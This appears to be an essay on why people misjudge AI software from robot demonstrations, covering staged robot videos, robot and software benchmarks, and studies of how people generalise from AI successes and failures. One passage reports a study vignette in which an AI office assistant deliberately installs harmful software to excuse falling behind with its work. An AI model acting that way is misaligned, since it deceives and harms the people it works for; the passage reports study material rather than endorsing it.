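Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes robots attempting chores such as washing a greasy pan and making a peanut butter sandwich, with an average success rate of 52 percent. A robot with that success rate has a 97 percent chance of producing at least one good video in five takes. Even a robot that succeeds 9 percent of the time has a 91 percent chance of producing one in 25 takes. Physical Intelligence published its success rate next to its videos, and viewers need that rate to judge how reliable the robots are. Uncut recordings also help, such as Figure's hour-long video of a humanoid sorting packages, in which the robot occasionally struggled and worked about four times slower than a person.

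Editors can also speed up the footage. Rivière and Denain found videos of robots tidying bedrooms that played at up to ten times real speed. A clip of a robot putting earphones into a charging case changed speed partway through, so they could only estimate that the robot was at least three times slower than a person.

A prepared setting is harder to spot because the preparation happens before the camera starts. The last plank in the Berkeley furniture video had purpose-built handles. A cooking robot worked with ingredients that people had already peeled and cut. In a training warehouse, Tesla's Optimus dropped a trash bag into an outdoor bin, but it hadn't taken the bag out of an indoor bin or tied it shut.

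The robot may also have trained on the same object shown in the video. When a Physical Intelligence robot unlocked a door, it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole. Rivière and Denain took this as a sign that it had trained on that lock. Such a video is accurate, but a viewer who concludes that the robot can open doors in general is assuming, without evidence, that its skill transfers to other doors.

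A person may be controlling the robot in a video. Rivière and Denain judged that Neo did not appear to be working autonomously in a video of it watering plants. In October 2026 the Chinese company Unitree released a promotional video in which its H2-X humanoid fights off an intruder and lifts a car off a trapped victim. *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays a robotics newsletter, notes that the video does not show whether an operator was controlling the robot.

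In the best-known case, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla event near Los Angeles in October 2024. Bloomberg reported a few days later that Tesla employees had remotely controlled many of these interactions, although the robots walked by themselves. A guest who believed the robots were fully autonomous could therefore have been wrong about the conversation, which was probably more impressive than the walking. In *Bodies, Brains and the Real World*, Shimel (2026) proposes judging humanoids more strictly, by whether customers keep paying for their work "without a human quietly standing behind the curtain".

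Even an honest video shows a robot at its best, which can be much better than its usual performance. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two humanoids tidying a bedroom in under two minutes. They were running Helix 02, which did no better in a place it had trained in than its successor did in unfamiliar homes. Figure's newer robots succeeded 56% of the time in unfamiliar homes, so someone who watched the video and expected a 90% success rate there would have overestimated it by 34 percentage points.

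### Software over the same period

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI systems freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best system met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Someone still relying on the October 2025 figure would have underestimated the best system by about 39 percentage points.

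The robots' 56 percent doesn't put them ahead of software, because the two percentages measure success at different tasks. A freelance project can take a professional days, while folding a towel takes a few seconds. Neither percentage measures how intelligent the system is. Change over time can be compared, and Claude Fable 5.2's score was more than 16 times the best score from 13 months before.

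AI models improved even faster at breaking into computer networks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got through the AI Security Institute's small test network. By December, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into the institute's hardest one, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to do. The newer models carried out original security research in the process, and the median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168.

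The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came between these two results, on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked with Claude on it, released it as 17 million lines of Lean, which also prove a more general version of the conjecture. The Lean community certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, after several independent checks. No robot result of 2026 compares with it, because mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, whereas most children can learn to fold a shirt.

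Software results need the same scrutiny as robot videos. No defenders responded to the attack on the institute's network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", but Alpöge steered the proof until then. On the Remote Labor Index, the best system fell short of the professional on nearly six projects out of ten. These conditions limit what the results prove about real attacks or unaided research, but software is still far more capable than you might guess from watching a clumsy robot.

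### Easy questions that models still get wrong

Software also fails at things that people find simple. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 544 questions in which Google researchers collected such failures. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote questions that at least one leading model of mid-2026 got wrong, and dropped any that more than one of four people missed. They arranged the rest in groups of four that differ only in details, such as names or colours.

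The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The people who checked the original questions, using only pen and paper, got 90.8 percent. The best models of late 2026 therefore make fewer errors than a typical person on this test, even though its designers built it from models' mistakes.

The researchers were more interested in consistency. They calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The top five models averaged 85.8 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4 percent. Its errors clustered on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. If they had fallen at random, its 97.8 percent accuracy on single tries would have given a score of only about 70 percent (0.978¹⁶).

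Across all 18 models, 73 percent of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, chiefly misjudging a position or direction and miscounting. More reasoning helped little on visual questions. When the researchers lowered the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its consistency score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on visual ones. Models were also consistently weak on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

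The 73 percent is a share of errors on a test that its designers filled with questions that models had failed, so it doesn't measure how often models misread pictures in general. But it suggests where to look for a link between software and robots, because a robot's controller has to estimate positions and directions constantly.

### Language models in charge of robots

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a test from the company Andon Labs, puts a language model in control of a robot that does errands such as passing someone the butter. The model picks from high-level actions, such as going forward, rotating or taking a picture, and doesn't have to work out how to move any joints. The best model scored 40 percent, while people averaged 95 percent. Models did worst at planning movements in several steps and at understanding what the people around them needed. The company's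 post *LLM robots can't pass butter* describes a robot that solved maths questions nobody in the office could, but kept driving off the stairs when asked to clean.

Anthropic ran a larger set of tests in July 2026. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on several robot bodies, most of them simulated, with several ways to control them. When models directly commanded a simulated arm, they completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. No model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. A legged robot needs about 83 commands a second, and the models produced one every few seconds at best, so the researchers paused the simulation while the models generated each command. The models would have done worse on a real robot, which can't be paused in this way.

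The researchers gave the models a cursor they could move over the camera image to identify objects and find out how far away they were. With it, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the kitchen tasks rose from 6 to 32 percent. Every model they tested with a compass got better at steering a robot dog. Most other visual aids, such as depth maps, helped little, and the stronger models did slightly worse when a written description replaced the picture. The researchers concluded that the models mainly needed to know where things were and which way they were facing.

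Ready-made controllers, which are separate neural networks already trained on robot data to walk or move an arm, helped even more. When an arm controller proposed each movement and the language model approved or changed it, every language model completed far more tasks than it had alone. On familiar tasks, they still did worse than the controller by itself because they overruled good suggestions. But on three new tasks that the controller always failed, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in a good share of attempts. The researchers warn that testing a language model in isolation will therefore understate what it could do with a robot.

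Tests with a real robot dog were less formal and went badly. Every model failed to walk it through one lap of the office corridors. In another exercise, Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target table reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until somebody stopped it.

These figures are probably out of date already. None of the tests included GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September.

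### From robots to software

These results make it possible to test the inference behind the clumsy-robot error on a single model. Claude Mythos Preview got through the AI Security Institute's small network in April. In the tests that Berman and colleagues published in July, it was the best model at controlling the arm directly, but it completed only 5.5 percent of the kitchen tasks. Anyone who judged its hacking ability by that score would have badly underestimated it. A higher score wouldn't have been much more informative, because the cursor raised its success on some of those tasks fivefold without changing its ability to attack a network.

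When a robot fails, the AI may not be at fault. Anthropic describes an exercise in which two teams programmed a robot dog, one of them with Claude's help. The people on the Claude team told the dog to move at one metre per second for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than five metres away, and the dog charged at it. Spectators would have seen an AI-controlled robot attack a table, although the cause was a human miscalculation.

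A robot's failures can sometimes indicate what software will get wrong. If a robot fails because its language model misjudged where something was in a picture, the same model will probably make similar mistakes when it reads a diagram or counts objects in a photograph. This inference applies only to software that works with images, and it requires knowing that vision caused the failure, which is hard to tell from watching. If a robot drops a cup because its gripper slipped, that is no evidence of how well the model interprets images.

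Better software makes robots somewhat better, mostly at tasks that can be done through code or a ready-made controller. Berman and colleagues found that the newer Claude models could write programs that kept a simulated robot dog balanced for nearly two seconds, even though they struggled to control its motors directly. This is a reason to expect robots to improve as language models do, but not to expect that a model that can prove theorems can also fold shirts.

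### Why a backflip says little about folding clothes

Even the same robot can do well at one task and fail at another. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in 2026, the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. In the same year, Berman and colleagues could not get a language model to make a humanoid robot stand up. The results differed because a sprinting robot uses a controller that engineers have built and trained for movement.

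Running and backflips are difficult, but they involve few contacts, so robots can practise them in simulation. Gordon reports that Deepak Pathak, head of the robotics company Skild AI, showed a video of a robot skipping down a pavement and pointed out that it was touching only the ground. The robot's weight and limb lengths stay the same, and the track it runs on doesn't change shape. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the company trained the lowest layer of Helix 02 entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 environments at once, and then transferred it directly to its robots.

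Handling a shirt is much less predictable than doing a backflip. The shirt may be inside out, with one sleeve trapped under a towel, and when the robot lifts a corner, the rest of the fabric moves. A sequence of movements that worked on the last shirt may not work on this one, so the robot has to look again after every movement and correct its grip, skills it doesn't need for a backflip.

Engineers also can't simply copy the folding skill from a machine that has it. The Conversation compares a laundry robot with rigid arms, overhead cameras and special grippers to a humanoid with five-fingered hands. The humanoid could learn from the other robot what a good fold looks like, but it would have to work out its own movements, and it might have to shift its hips and feet to avoid falling as it reached across the table. The backflip is some evidence that the humanoid could keep its balance while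 doing this.

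## How people generalise from one success or failure

Nobody can test an AI on every task, so people watch it do a few and guess about the rest. If they rely on human projection, the assumption that what is easy for people is easy for AI, they will form a very low opinion of robots, because most of the tasks robots fumble, such as picking up a cup, are very easy for people.

### Why an easy failure looks worse than a hard one

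The economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe human projection with a two-part model. The first part is a theory of ability borrowed from standardised testing, in which each person or machine has a single level of ability and each task has a level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Success is therefore stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy.

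For example, suppose that a system is either strong or weak, and that an observer thinks both equally likely. Strong systems pass an easy task 98 percent of the time and a hard one 60 percent of the time. Weak systems pass them 60 and 20 percent of the time. If the system fails the easy task, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives the chance that it is strong:

(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 0.05

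The same calculation works for the other three results and also gives the success rate the observer should expect on another hard task.

| What the observer has seen | Chance that the system is strong | Expected success on another hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 40% |
| It passed a hard task | 75% | 50% |
| It passed an easy task | 62% | 45% |
| It failed a hard task | 33% | 33% |
| It failed an easy task | 5% | 22% |

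Failing the easy task does the most damage because strong systems almost never fail it.

The second part of the model is the projection itself. People know how hard a task is for other people but have only a vague idea of how hard it is for an AI, so they mix the two:

perceived difficulty for AI = *λ* × difficulty for people + (1 − *λ*) × true difficulty for AI

Here *λ* runs from 0, for someone who ignores human difficulty, to 1, for someone who relies on it completely. If a task has a difficulty of 90 for people and 20 for AI, someone with a *λ* of 0.5 will estimate its difficulty for AI at 55. The less people know about AI, the higher their *λ* is likely to be.

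The inference also requires the two tasks to depend on the same ability. Suppose the observer wants to know whether a system is strong at proving theorems, and the easy task is picking up a cup. If strong and weak theorem provers both drop the cup 21 percent of the time, the chance that the system is strong after it drops the cup is

(0.5 × 0.21) / (0.5 × 0.21 + 0.5 × 0.21) = 0.5

This is what the observer believed before, so the dropped cup has told them nothing.

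In most real cases, the observer can't be sure whether the tasks are related. Let *r* be the probability that they depend on the same ability. With the numbers above, if the system fails an easy task, the chance that it is strong is about 0.50 − 0.45*r*. That is 5 percent if the tasks are certainly related and about 45 percent if there is a one in ten chance that they are. So what people conclude from a stumbling robot depends heavily on how likely they think it is that its task is related to the one they care about.

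### Testing human projection

To test whether people think this way, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured how hard each problem was for people by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent for the average adult, and it failed about a fifth of the problems whether they were easy or hard for people. The model is now outdated, but the experiment was about what people expected of it.

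One group of 222 participants predicted how a randomly chosen person would do on ten of the problems, and another group of 911 predicted how ChatGPT would do. For every 10-percentage-point increase in a problem's difficulty for humans, the predicted success rate fell by about 6.5 points for the person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual success rate hardly changed with human difficulty.

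On average, participants expected ChatGPT to get 80 percent of the maths problems right, which was very close to its actual score. But they overestimated it on the easiest problems, where they expected about 90 percent, and underestimated it on the hardest, where they expected 65 percent. It actually scored roughly 80 percent on both. Asking participants only how good ChatGPT was at maths would have missed both errors.

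People seemed to project only about half as much onto ChatGPT as onto a person, possibly just because they thought ChatGPT was better at maths overall. That belief could by itself flatten the slope used to measure projection. When Dreyfuss and Raux looked only at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the human test-takers, the slope for humans was almost the same as for ChatGPT.

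In the next stage, participants predicted the result on a hard problem, learned how the same person or ChatGPT had done on a different problem, and then predicted again. A success raised expectations of ChatGPT more if the problem was hard for people, with a difference of about 13 points between the easiest and hardest problems. A failure lowered expectations more if the problem was easy, but this difference was only about 5 points. In an MIT IDE interview, *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux said that people overreact "to both hard successes and easy mistakes". The experiment gives stronger evidence for the overreaction to hard successes.

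The weaker effect is a problem for the clumsy-robot hypothesis, which relies on mistakes at easy tasks. The effect may be weaker because people also consider how similar two tasks are. An easy maths problem doesn't much resemble a hard one, so failing it may count for less. If so, dropping a cup should count for very little when people judge whether an AI can prove a theorem.

Easy mistakes had clearer effects in an experiment with a real product. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData, matches each question to a stock of answers checked by humans. Its answers are sound, but it sometimes answers a different question from the one asked. When asked which car seat to buy, for example, it might explain where to install one or discuss brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

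Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents five real conversations with Dewey. The first three contained useful answers and the last two useless ones. In those two, half the parents saw mistakes that a person might make, and half saw stranger mistakes that other parents had rated as equally useless. The strange mistakes reduced parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy 80 percent more than the understandable ones did, and their trust in it 75 percent more.

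Afterwards, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of articles. Among those who had seen understandable mistakes, 49 percent chose the chatbot, compared with 39 percent of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 percent of the first group and 1.3 percent of the second used it. Those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the change in beliefs is much better established than the change in use.

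*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found no clear difference in people's willingness to use an AI tool after it made errors on easy tasks rather than hard ones. In the experiment, 577 American adults watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They could then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. But it was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

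The sample was large enough to reliably detect a difference of about five cents, so a smaller effect is possible. On a questionnaire, however, errors on easy tasks lowered people's expectations of how well they would perform with AI more than errors on hard tasks did. People may therefore think less of a system that makes silly mistakes without becoming much less willing to pay for it.

The two experiments also gave people different amounts of evidence. Participants in the maths experiment saw one result, whereas those in the diagram experiment saw ten and then a summary. After ten diagrams, people can fairly easily notice that a tool fails at simple ones and manages complex ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unhumanlike pattern of errors once they can predict it. People trust calculators, for example, even though calculators can't hold a conversation. If this is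 right, human projection should be strongest in people who have seen only one or two clips of a robot.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) shows how hard it is to study obvious mistakes outside a purpose-built experiment. As a stand-in for such mistakes, it used cases in which an AI recommendation contradicted a participant who was already at least 90 percent sure and who barely changed their mind. On the next task, these participants revised their beliefs in 10.7 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent otherwise. The mistake may have put them off the AI, but the gap could also arise because people who rarely listen to the AI produce more of these cases and tend to ignore its next recommendation. When the analysis allowed for this, the results were mixed.

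### All-or-nothing decisions

People who believe in a single level of ability will find it hard to use an AI for some tasks and not others. If it beats humans at one task, they will conclude that it is more able and should beat them at the rest. In the extreme case where *λ* is 1, Dreyfuss and Raux prove that splitting the work is never a stable choice, so people end up using the AI for everything or for nothing. They can always go on using it for nothing, because they never see the results that would change their minds. The unseen-software hypothesis is a similar claim about people who don't encounter what software can do.

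To test the prediction, participants gave 60 maths problems, one at a time, to a human or an AI and saw whether each answer was right. Humans solved 78 percent of the easy half and 23 percent of the hard half, while the AI solved 66 percent of each. Participants then chose who would do a final batch of ten easy and ten hard problems.

| Choice for the final batch | Expected correct answers out of 20 |
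|---|---|
| Humans for easy problems, AI for hard ones | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 13.2 |
| Humans for everything | 10.1 |
| AI for easy problems, humans for hard ones | 8.9 |

In one version, the AI was called Morgan and had a humanlike logo, and its sample answers appeared on the screen as if someone was typing them. In the other, the instructions called it a "black box" and did not compare it to a person. Of the 59 people who worked with Morgan, 34 percent chose the AI for everything, compared with 15 percent of the 58 who had the black box. The best choice was to split the work, which 73 percent of the black box group did, compared with 55 percent of the Morgan group.

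The second finding is less secure. In an earlier round with 309 people, Dreyfuss and Raux also found that fewer chose the AI for everything when it was a black box, but they didn't find that more made the best choice. They concluded that many participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" and repeated the experiment with the smaller sample. The explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the first results.

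This experiment is relevant to the polished-robot hypothesis because a humanlike presentation led people to rely on the AI for tasks that humans did better. The presentation consisted of a name, a logo and a typing effect, so an AI evidently doesn't need a face or limbs to seem humanlike. A robot that has them might have a stronger effect.

### From one task to another

School maths problems are all fairly similar, so the experiments above give little idea of how far people generalise. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) used questions from 79 tests, in subjects ranging from law to logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer one question correctly. They then saw how it had answered another question and could change their estimate.

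For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how the model answered one didn't change whether people expected it to answer the other correctly. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, had little bearing on whether people expected the model to do arithmetic. The researchers therefore had to search for pairs that did affect people's beliefs, and eventually collected 18,972 judgments. People seem to ask whether two tasks belong together and usually decide that they don't, so in the terms of the example above, they don't assume that *r* is 1.

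People generalise more from failures than from successes. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict when people would change their estimates, and applied it to 10,000 random pairs of questions. On average, the predicted chance of a change was 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colours was unlikely to change people's expectations for a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was likely to. This is closer to the clumsy-robot pattern, since failure at a trivial task lowers expectations for a difficult and only loosely related one.

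Generalising badly can also make a better AI less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who tries both might use the first only for arithmetic and get every answer right. If they assume the second can do all maths and give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, a third of the answers will be wrong.

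This may have happened with GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models in the study and now long out of date. People's predictions matched GPT-4's performance better than any other model's when the researchers weighted right and wrong answers equally. But GPT-4 came last when they weighted wrong answers heavily, as a cautious user should. This result fits the idea that success on hard tasks makes people overconfident, though the margins in the second comparison were tiny and the researchers used the small language model's estimates in place of people's actual predictions.

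If people think an AI is about equally good at everything, they will see one result as informative about all the others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of this in an experiment with 203 people. Participants answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths, and guessed how another person or an AI had done on the same questions. They expected the AI to do better than a person and to vary less from one kind of problem to another. Expecting an AI to do about equally well in every subject isn't quite the same as expecting one that is better in one subject to be better in the others, but both expectations make it tempting to judge an AI from a single subject.

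*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes a study in which 240 participants used the same simulated AI for three kinds of work that had little in common: checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy separately for each. If a participant's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one kind of work, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. As participants saw more results, they revised their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule required, so a bad first impression could last for some time.

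This carry-over is substantial, but it would fade quickly. If people carried about a third of each change over to the next kind of work, a failure that lowered their estimate by 10 points for one kind would lower it by 3 or 4 points for the next and by about 1 point for the one after that.

Seeing an AI do more things doesn't necessarily make people think it's more intelligent. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, showed 270 Reddit users an assistant that either only summarised a post or summarised it, labelled its topic and checked its facts. People who saw all three functions thought the assistant could do more kinds of things, but they didn't reliably rate it as more intelligent, perhaps because the extra functions weren't difficult enough to impress them.

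### From one system to another

The clumsy-robot hypothesis also depends on people judging one AI by another's failure. Algorithmic transference is the tendency to generalise from one AI system's failure to other AI systems more than from one person's failure to other people. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) introduced the term and tested the idea in 13 studies with 3,724 participants.

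In the first study, participants read about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy whose state-funded care fell from 56 to 32 hours a week. Half of them read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to get such calculations wrong. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Studies of a nationally representative sample and of people with a background in technology found similar gaps of roughly half a point.

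These three studies had no group that read about no failure, so people might expect algorithms to make more mistakes whatever they have just read. In a later study, Longoni and colleagues told everyone that between 35 and 40 percent of unemployment benefit calculations were wrong, and the gap remained. Participants also thought that algorithms were much more alike than people were, and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap. When the researchers told people that the algorithms had little in common, the gap disappeared.

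Treating AI systems as alike is sometimes reasonable. Two chatbots built on the same model will probably share its faults, whereas two clerks in different states have little reason to make the same error. But Longoni and colleagues point out that state agencies buy their systems from different companies or build their own, so Arkansas's failure is weak evidence about Kentucky's software. A robot arm and a theorem prover could have even less in common, though they could also run on the same model.

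Studies of misconduct, rather than incompetence, have only partly reproduced the difference in how people generalise about AIs and humans. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) described an office assistant that deliberately installed harmful software as an excuse for falling behind with its work. When the assistant was called "a chatbot assistant" or "a personal assistant", participants thought worse of other assistants of the same kind, and the effect was no larger for chatbots than for humans. In a second study, the assistant had a name, and participants judged AIs or humans in general. The misconduct made them think worse of AIs but not of humans.

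The results may differ because the groups differ in breadth. Few people would think worse of humanity because of one dishonest assistant, but "AI" may seem like a narrower category than it is. Biswas and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Richardson and co-workers had people use several algorithms for different prediction tasks. One algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. Of the experiments here, this comes closest to the kind of generalisation the clumsy-robot hypothesis assumes, because it extended to other systems doing other work.

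### Whether knowledge and experience help

Knowledge and experience don't seem to prevent these errors. If they did, the errors would matter less, because lawmakers can consult experts and many voters now use AI regularly. In the study by Longoni and colleagues, people with technology backgrounds generalised from an algorithm's failure about as much as everyone else. In a separate sample, people who did well on a 16-question quiz about AI and algorithms were no less prone to it.

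Experience with AI also didn't help people predict its decisions more accurately in an experiment by He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*. Participants made economic choices, such as how much risk to take, and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, their average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose what they had chosen. The participants were projecting their preferences rather than their abilities, but the result suggests that using a chatbot often doesn't teach people how it differs from them.

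People judge an AI's accuracy better when they get direct feedback. In the trivia experiment, people who learned the true scores after each round adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six rounds. But even after 16 rounds, they rated a high-scoring AI about 0.6 points out of 12 higher than an equally accurate person. Most users never get feedback on how often their chatbot is right.

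Human projection may also be a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing else, which is why Dreyfuss and Raux don't call it a bias. Someone who judged each task separately would avoid projection's errors but would need much more evidence, and might give up on a useful AI before collecting that evidence. Projection also works well where how hard a task is for humans predicts whether AI can do it, as on METR's software tasks.

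### From a robot to software

All of these experiments used software or written descriptions of it. Applying them to robots is a large extrapolation, because when someone sees a robot stumble and draws conclusions about software, the task changes, usually the system does too, and the AI no longer has a body.

| Experiments | Generalising to a different task | Generalising to a different system | Generalising from a robot to software |
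|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfuss and Raux | Yes, between maths problems | No | No |
| Vafa and colleagues | Yes, across 79 tests | No | No |
| Biswas and colleagues | Yes, between unrelated kinds of work | No | No |
| Longoni and colleagues | Only between similar government jobs | Yes | No |
| Manoli and colleagues | No, they asked about moral character | Yes | No |

The evidence is mixed. People rarely generalise between unrelated questions, which suggests that they would ignore a robot dropping a cup when judging a theorem prover. But they do generalise between AI systems, and trivial failures seem to affect their judgments more widely than successes do. Studies of how people react to a robot's errors can't show whether those errors change judgments of other AI systems if participants are asked only about that robot.

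A direct test would need at least three groups. The first would watch an AI model controlling a robot arm try to put a bowl in a drawer and fail. The second would watch the same model try to drag a picture of a bowl into a picture of a drawer on a screen and fail. The third would watch a video unrelated to AI. Everyone would then estimate how often the best current software succeeds at tasks with known success rates, such as completing freelance projects to a professional standard.

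The clumsy-robot hypothesis predicts that the first group will give lower estimates than either of the other two groups. Because the true success rates are known, the experiment would also show whether watching the robot made people's estimates less accurate or happened to correct an exaggerated opinion of software.

Two additions would help to explain the result. Some participants could watch the robot fail at something that people also find hard, such as juggling. This should lower their confidence less than the failure with the bowl if they are judging the robot as they would a person, but about as much if they are simply disappointed with robots. Other participants could learn that the robot and the software run on the same model, which would give them a good reason to connect the two. For a fair comparison, researchers would also need to check beforehand that people find the physical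 and on-screen versions equally easy.

The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the robot's failure lowers people's opinion of the robot by 10 points, and they carry over 3.5 points to software, as they did between tasks in the study by Biswas and colleagues. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, the effect is 0.14 standard deviations. Detecting it with the usual 80 percent probability would take about 800 people per group. An experiment with about 100 people per group, which is common in this field, would probably miss it.

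The presenter's wording would also matter. Introducing the machine as "an AI" rather than "a robot arm" invites people to put it in the same category as ChatGPT. The researchers could vary the wording too, and it might matter more than anything the robot does.

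## Experiments with robots: presence, appearance and error

Researchers have run experiments with robots since at least the early 2000s, mostly to learn how to design machines that people will accept. These experiments can also isolate the effect of a body, because a researcher can have a robot, an animated figure and a voice give identical advice and compare how people respond.

These experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Liking is how pleasant people find a robot. Rated competence, which includes measures of perceived intelligence, is how able they think it is. Reliance is behavior, such as following the robot's directions or leaving a job to it. Someone can like a robot they think is stupid, or follow directions from one they don't trust.

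### In the room, on video or on a screen

Most people who have seen a humanoid robot have probably seen it on video. A filmed robot has a body but isn't in the room with the viewer, and embodiment and presence may have different effects. Li drew this distinction in a 2015 review, and *Does the Goal Matter?* (Perugia, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues, 2021) used it in an experiment with 45 people. Participants watched facial expressions on a physical robot, a film of the same robot, an animated figure and a filmed human, and named the emotion each time. People tend to mimic the expressions of someone they like, but the artificial face that participants rated most likeable, humanlike and present was the one they mimicked least. Perugia and colleagues suggest that a likeable face distracted participants when they had to name emotions. So it is risky to infer what people think of a robot from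 how they behave towards it.

Comparisons between physical robots and their substitutes usually favour the robot. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019) reviewed 65 studies published between 2003 and 2017. By its percentages, 41 studies favoured the physical robot outright, ten did so on balance, ten found no clear difference, and four leaned towards the version without a physical body. The review also separated people's opinions of the robot from how well they did the task.

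| Outcome | Favoured the physical robot | No clear difference | Favoured the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the robot or other agent | 43 | 7 | 7 |
| People's performance on the task | 37 | 12 | 3 |

The review gives a total of 57 studies for each row, but the second row adds up to only 52. Task performance here means how well the person did. In one study, for example, people scored higher in a negotiation with a robot called eMuu than with an on-screen version of it. That result doesn't show whether they judged the robot's abilities correctly.

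These counts are unlikely to be due to luck. If a body made no difference, a study using the usual statistical threshold would favour the robot about 2.5 percent of the time, so 43 favourable results would require some 1,700 studies. Researchers who tested ten unrelated measures and reported whichever favoured the robot would get a favourable result about 22 percent of the time (1 − 0.975¹⁰). Even then, 43 such results would require about 190 studies, most of them unpublished. A physical robot therefore probably improves people's opinions, but these counts don't show by how much.

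The review's count also doesn't show which opinions improve, because it combines liking, trust, enjoyment and perceived intelligence. A robot could do well in the count just by being more fun. Deng and colleagues describe a study by Segura and co-workers in which people chose to interact with a robot more often than with its on-screen double and found it less annoying, but their ratings of the two did not reflect that preference. The reviewers think a version without a body is good enough for an information kiosk, or when people have to reveal personal details.

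Bainbridge and colleagues (2011), in *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, came closer to measuring reliance. Participants moved books around with the help of a humanoid robot, which was either in the room or on a live video feed. The researchers looked at how people greeted the robot, whether they cooperated with it and trusted it, and how much personal space they gave it. People readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both versions, but they were more likely to follow its unusual request to throw books in the trash when it was in the room.

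This difference between the two groups has at least two possible explanations. People may have assumed that a robot in the room had a good reason for its request, which would be a judgment about its competence. Or they may have found it harder to refuse a request made in person, which would involve no mistake about the robot's abilities. The difference fits both explanations, but only the first supports the polished-robot hypothesis.

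### Watching a machine at work

People can also watch a robot work, unlike software. Pennanen, Linkola and colleagues, in *From Product to Producer* (2025), tested whether this affects how creative a machine seems. In a preliminary study with 30 people and a main study with 60, participants judged drawings made by two robots, a plotter (a machine that moves a pen across paper) and a robot arm. They saw either the finished drawing alone, the drawing and the process of making it, or the drawing, the process and the robot.

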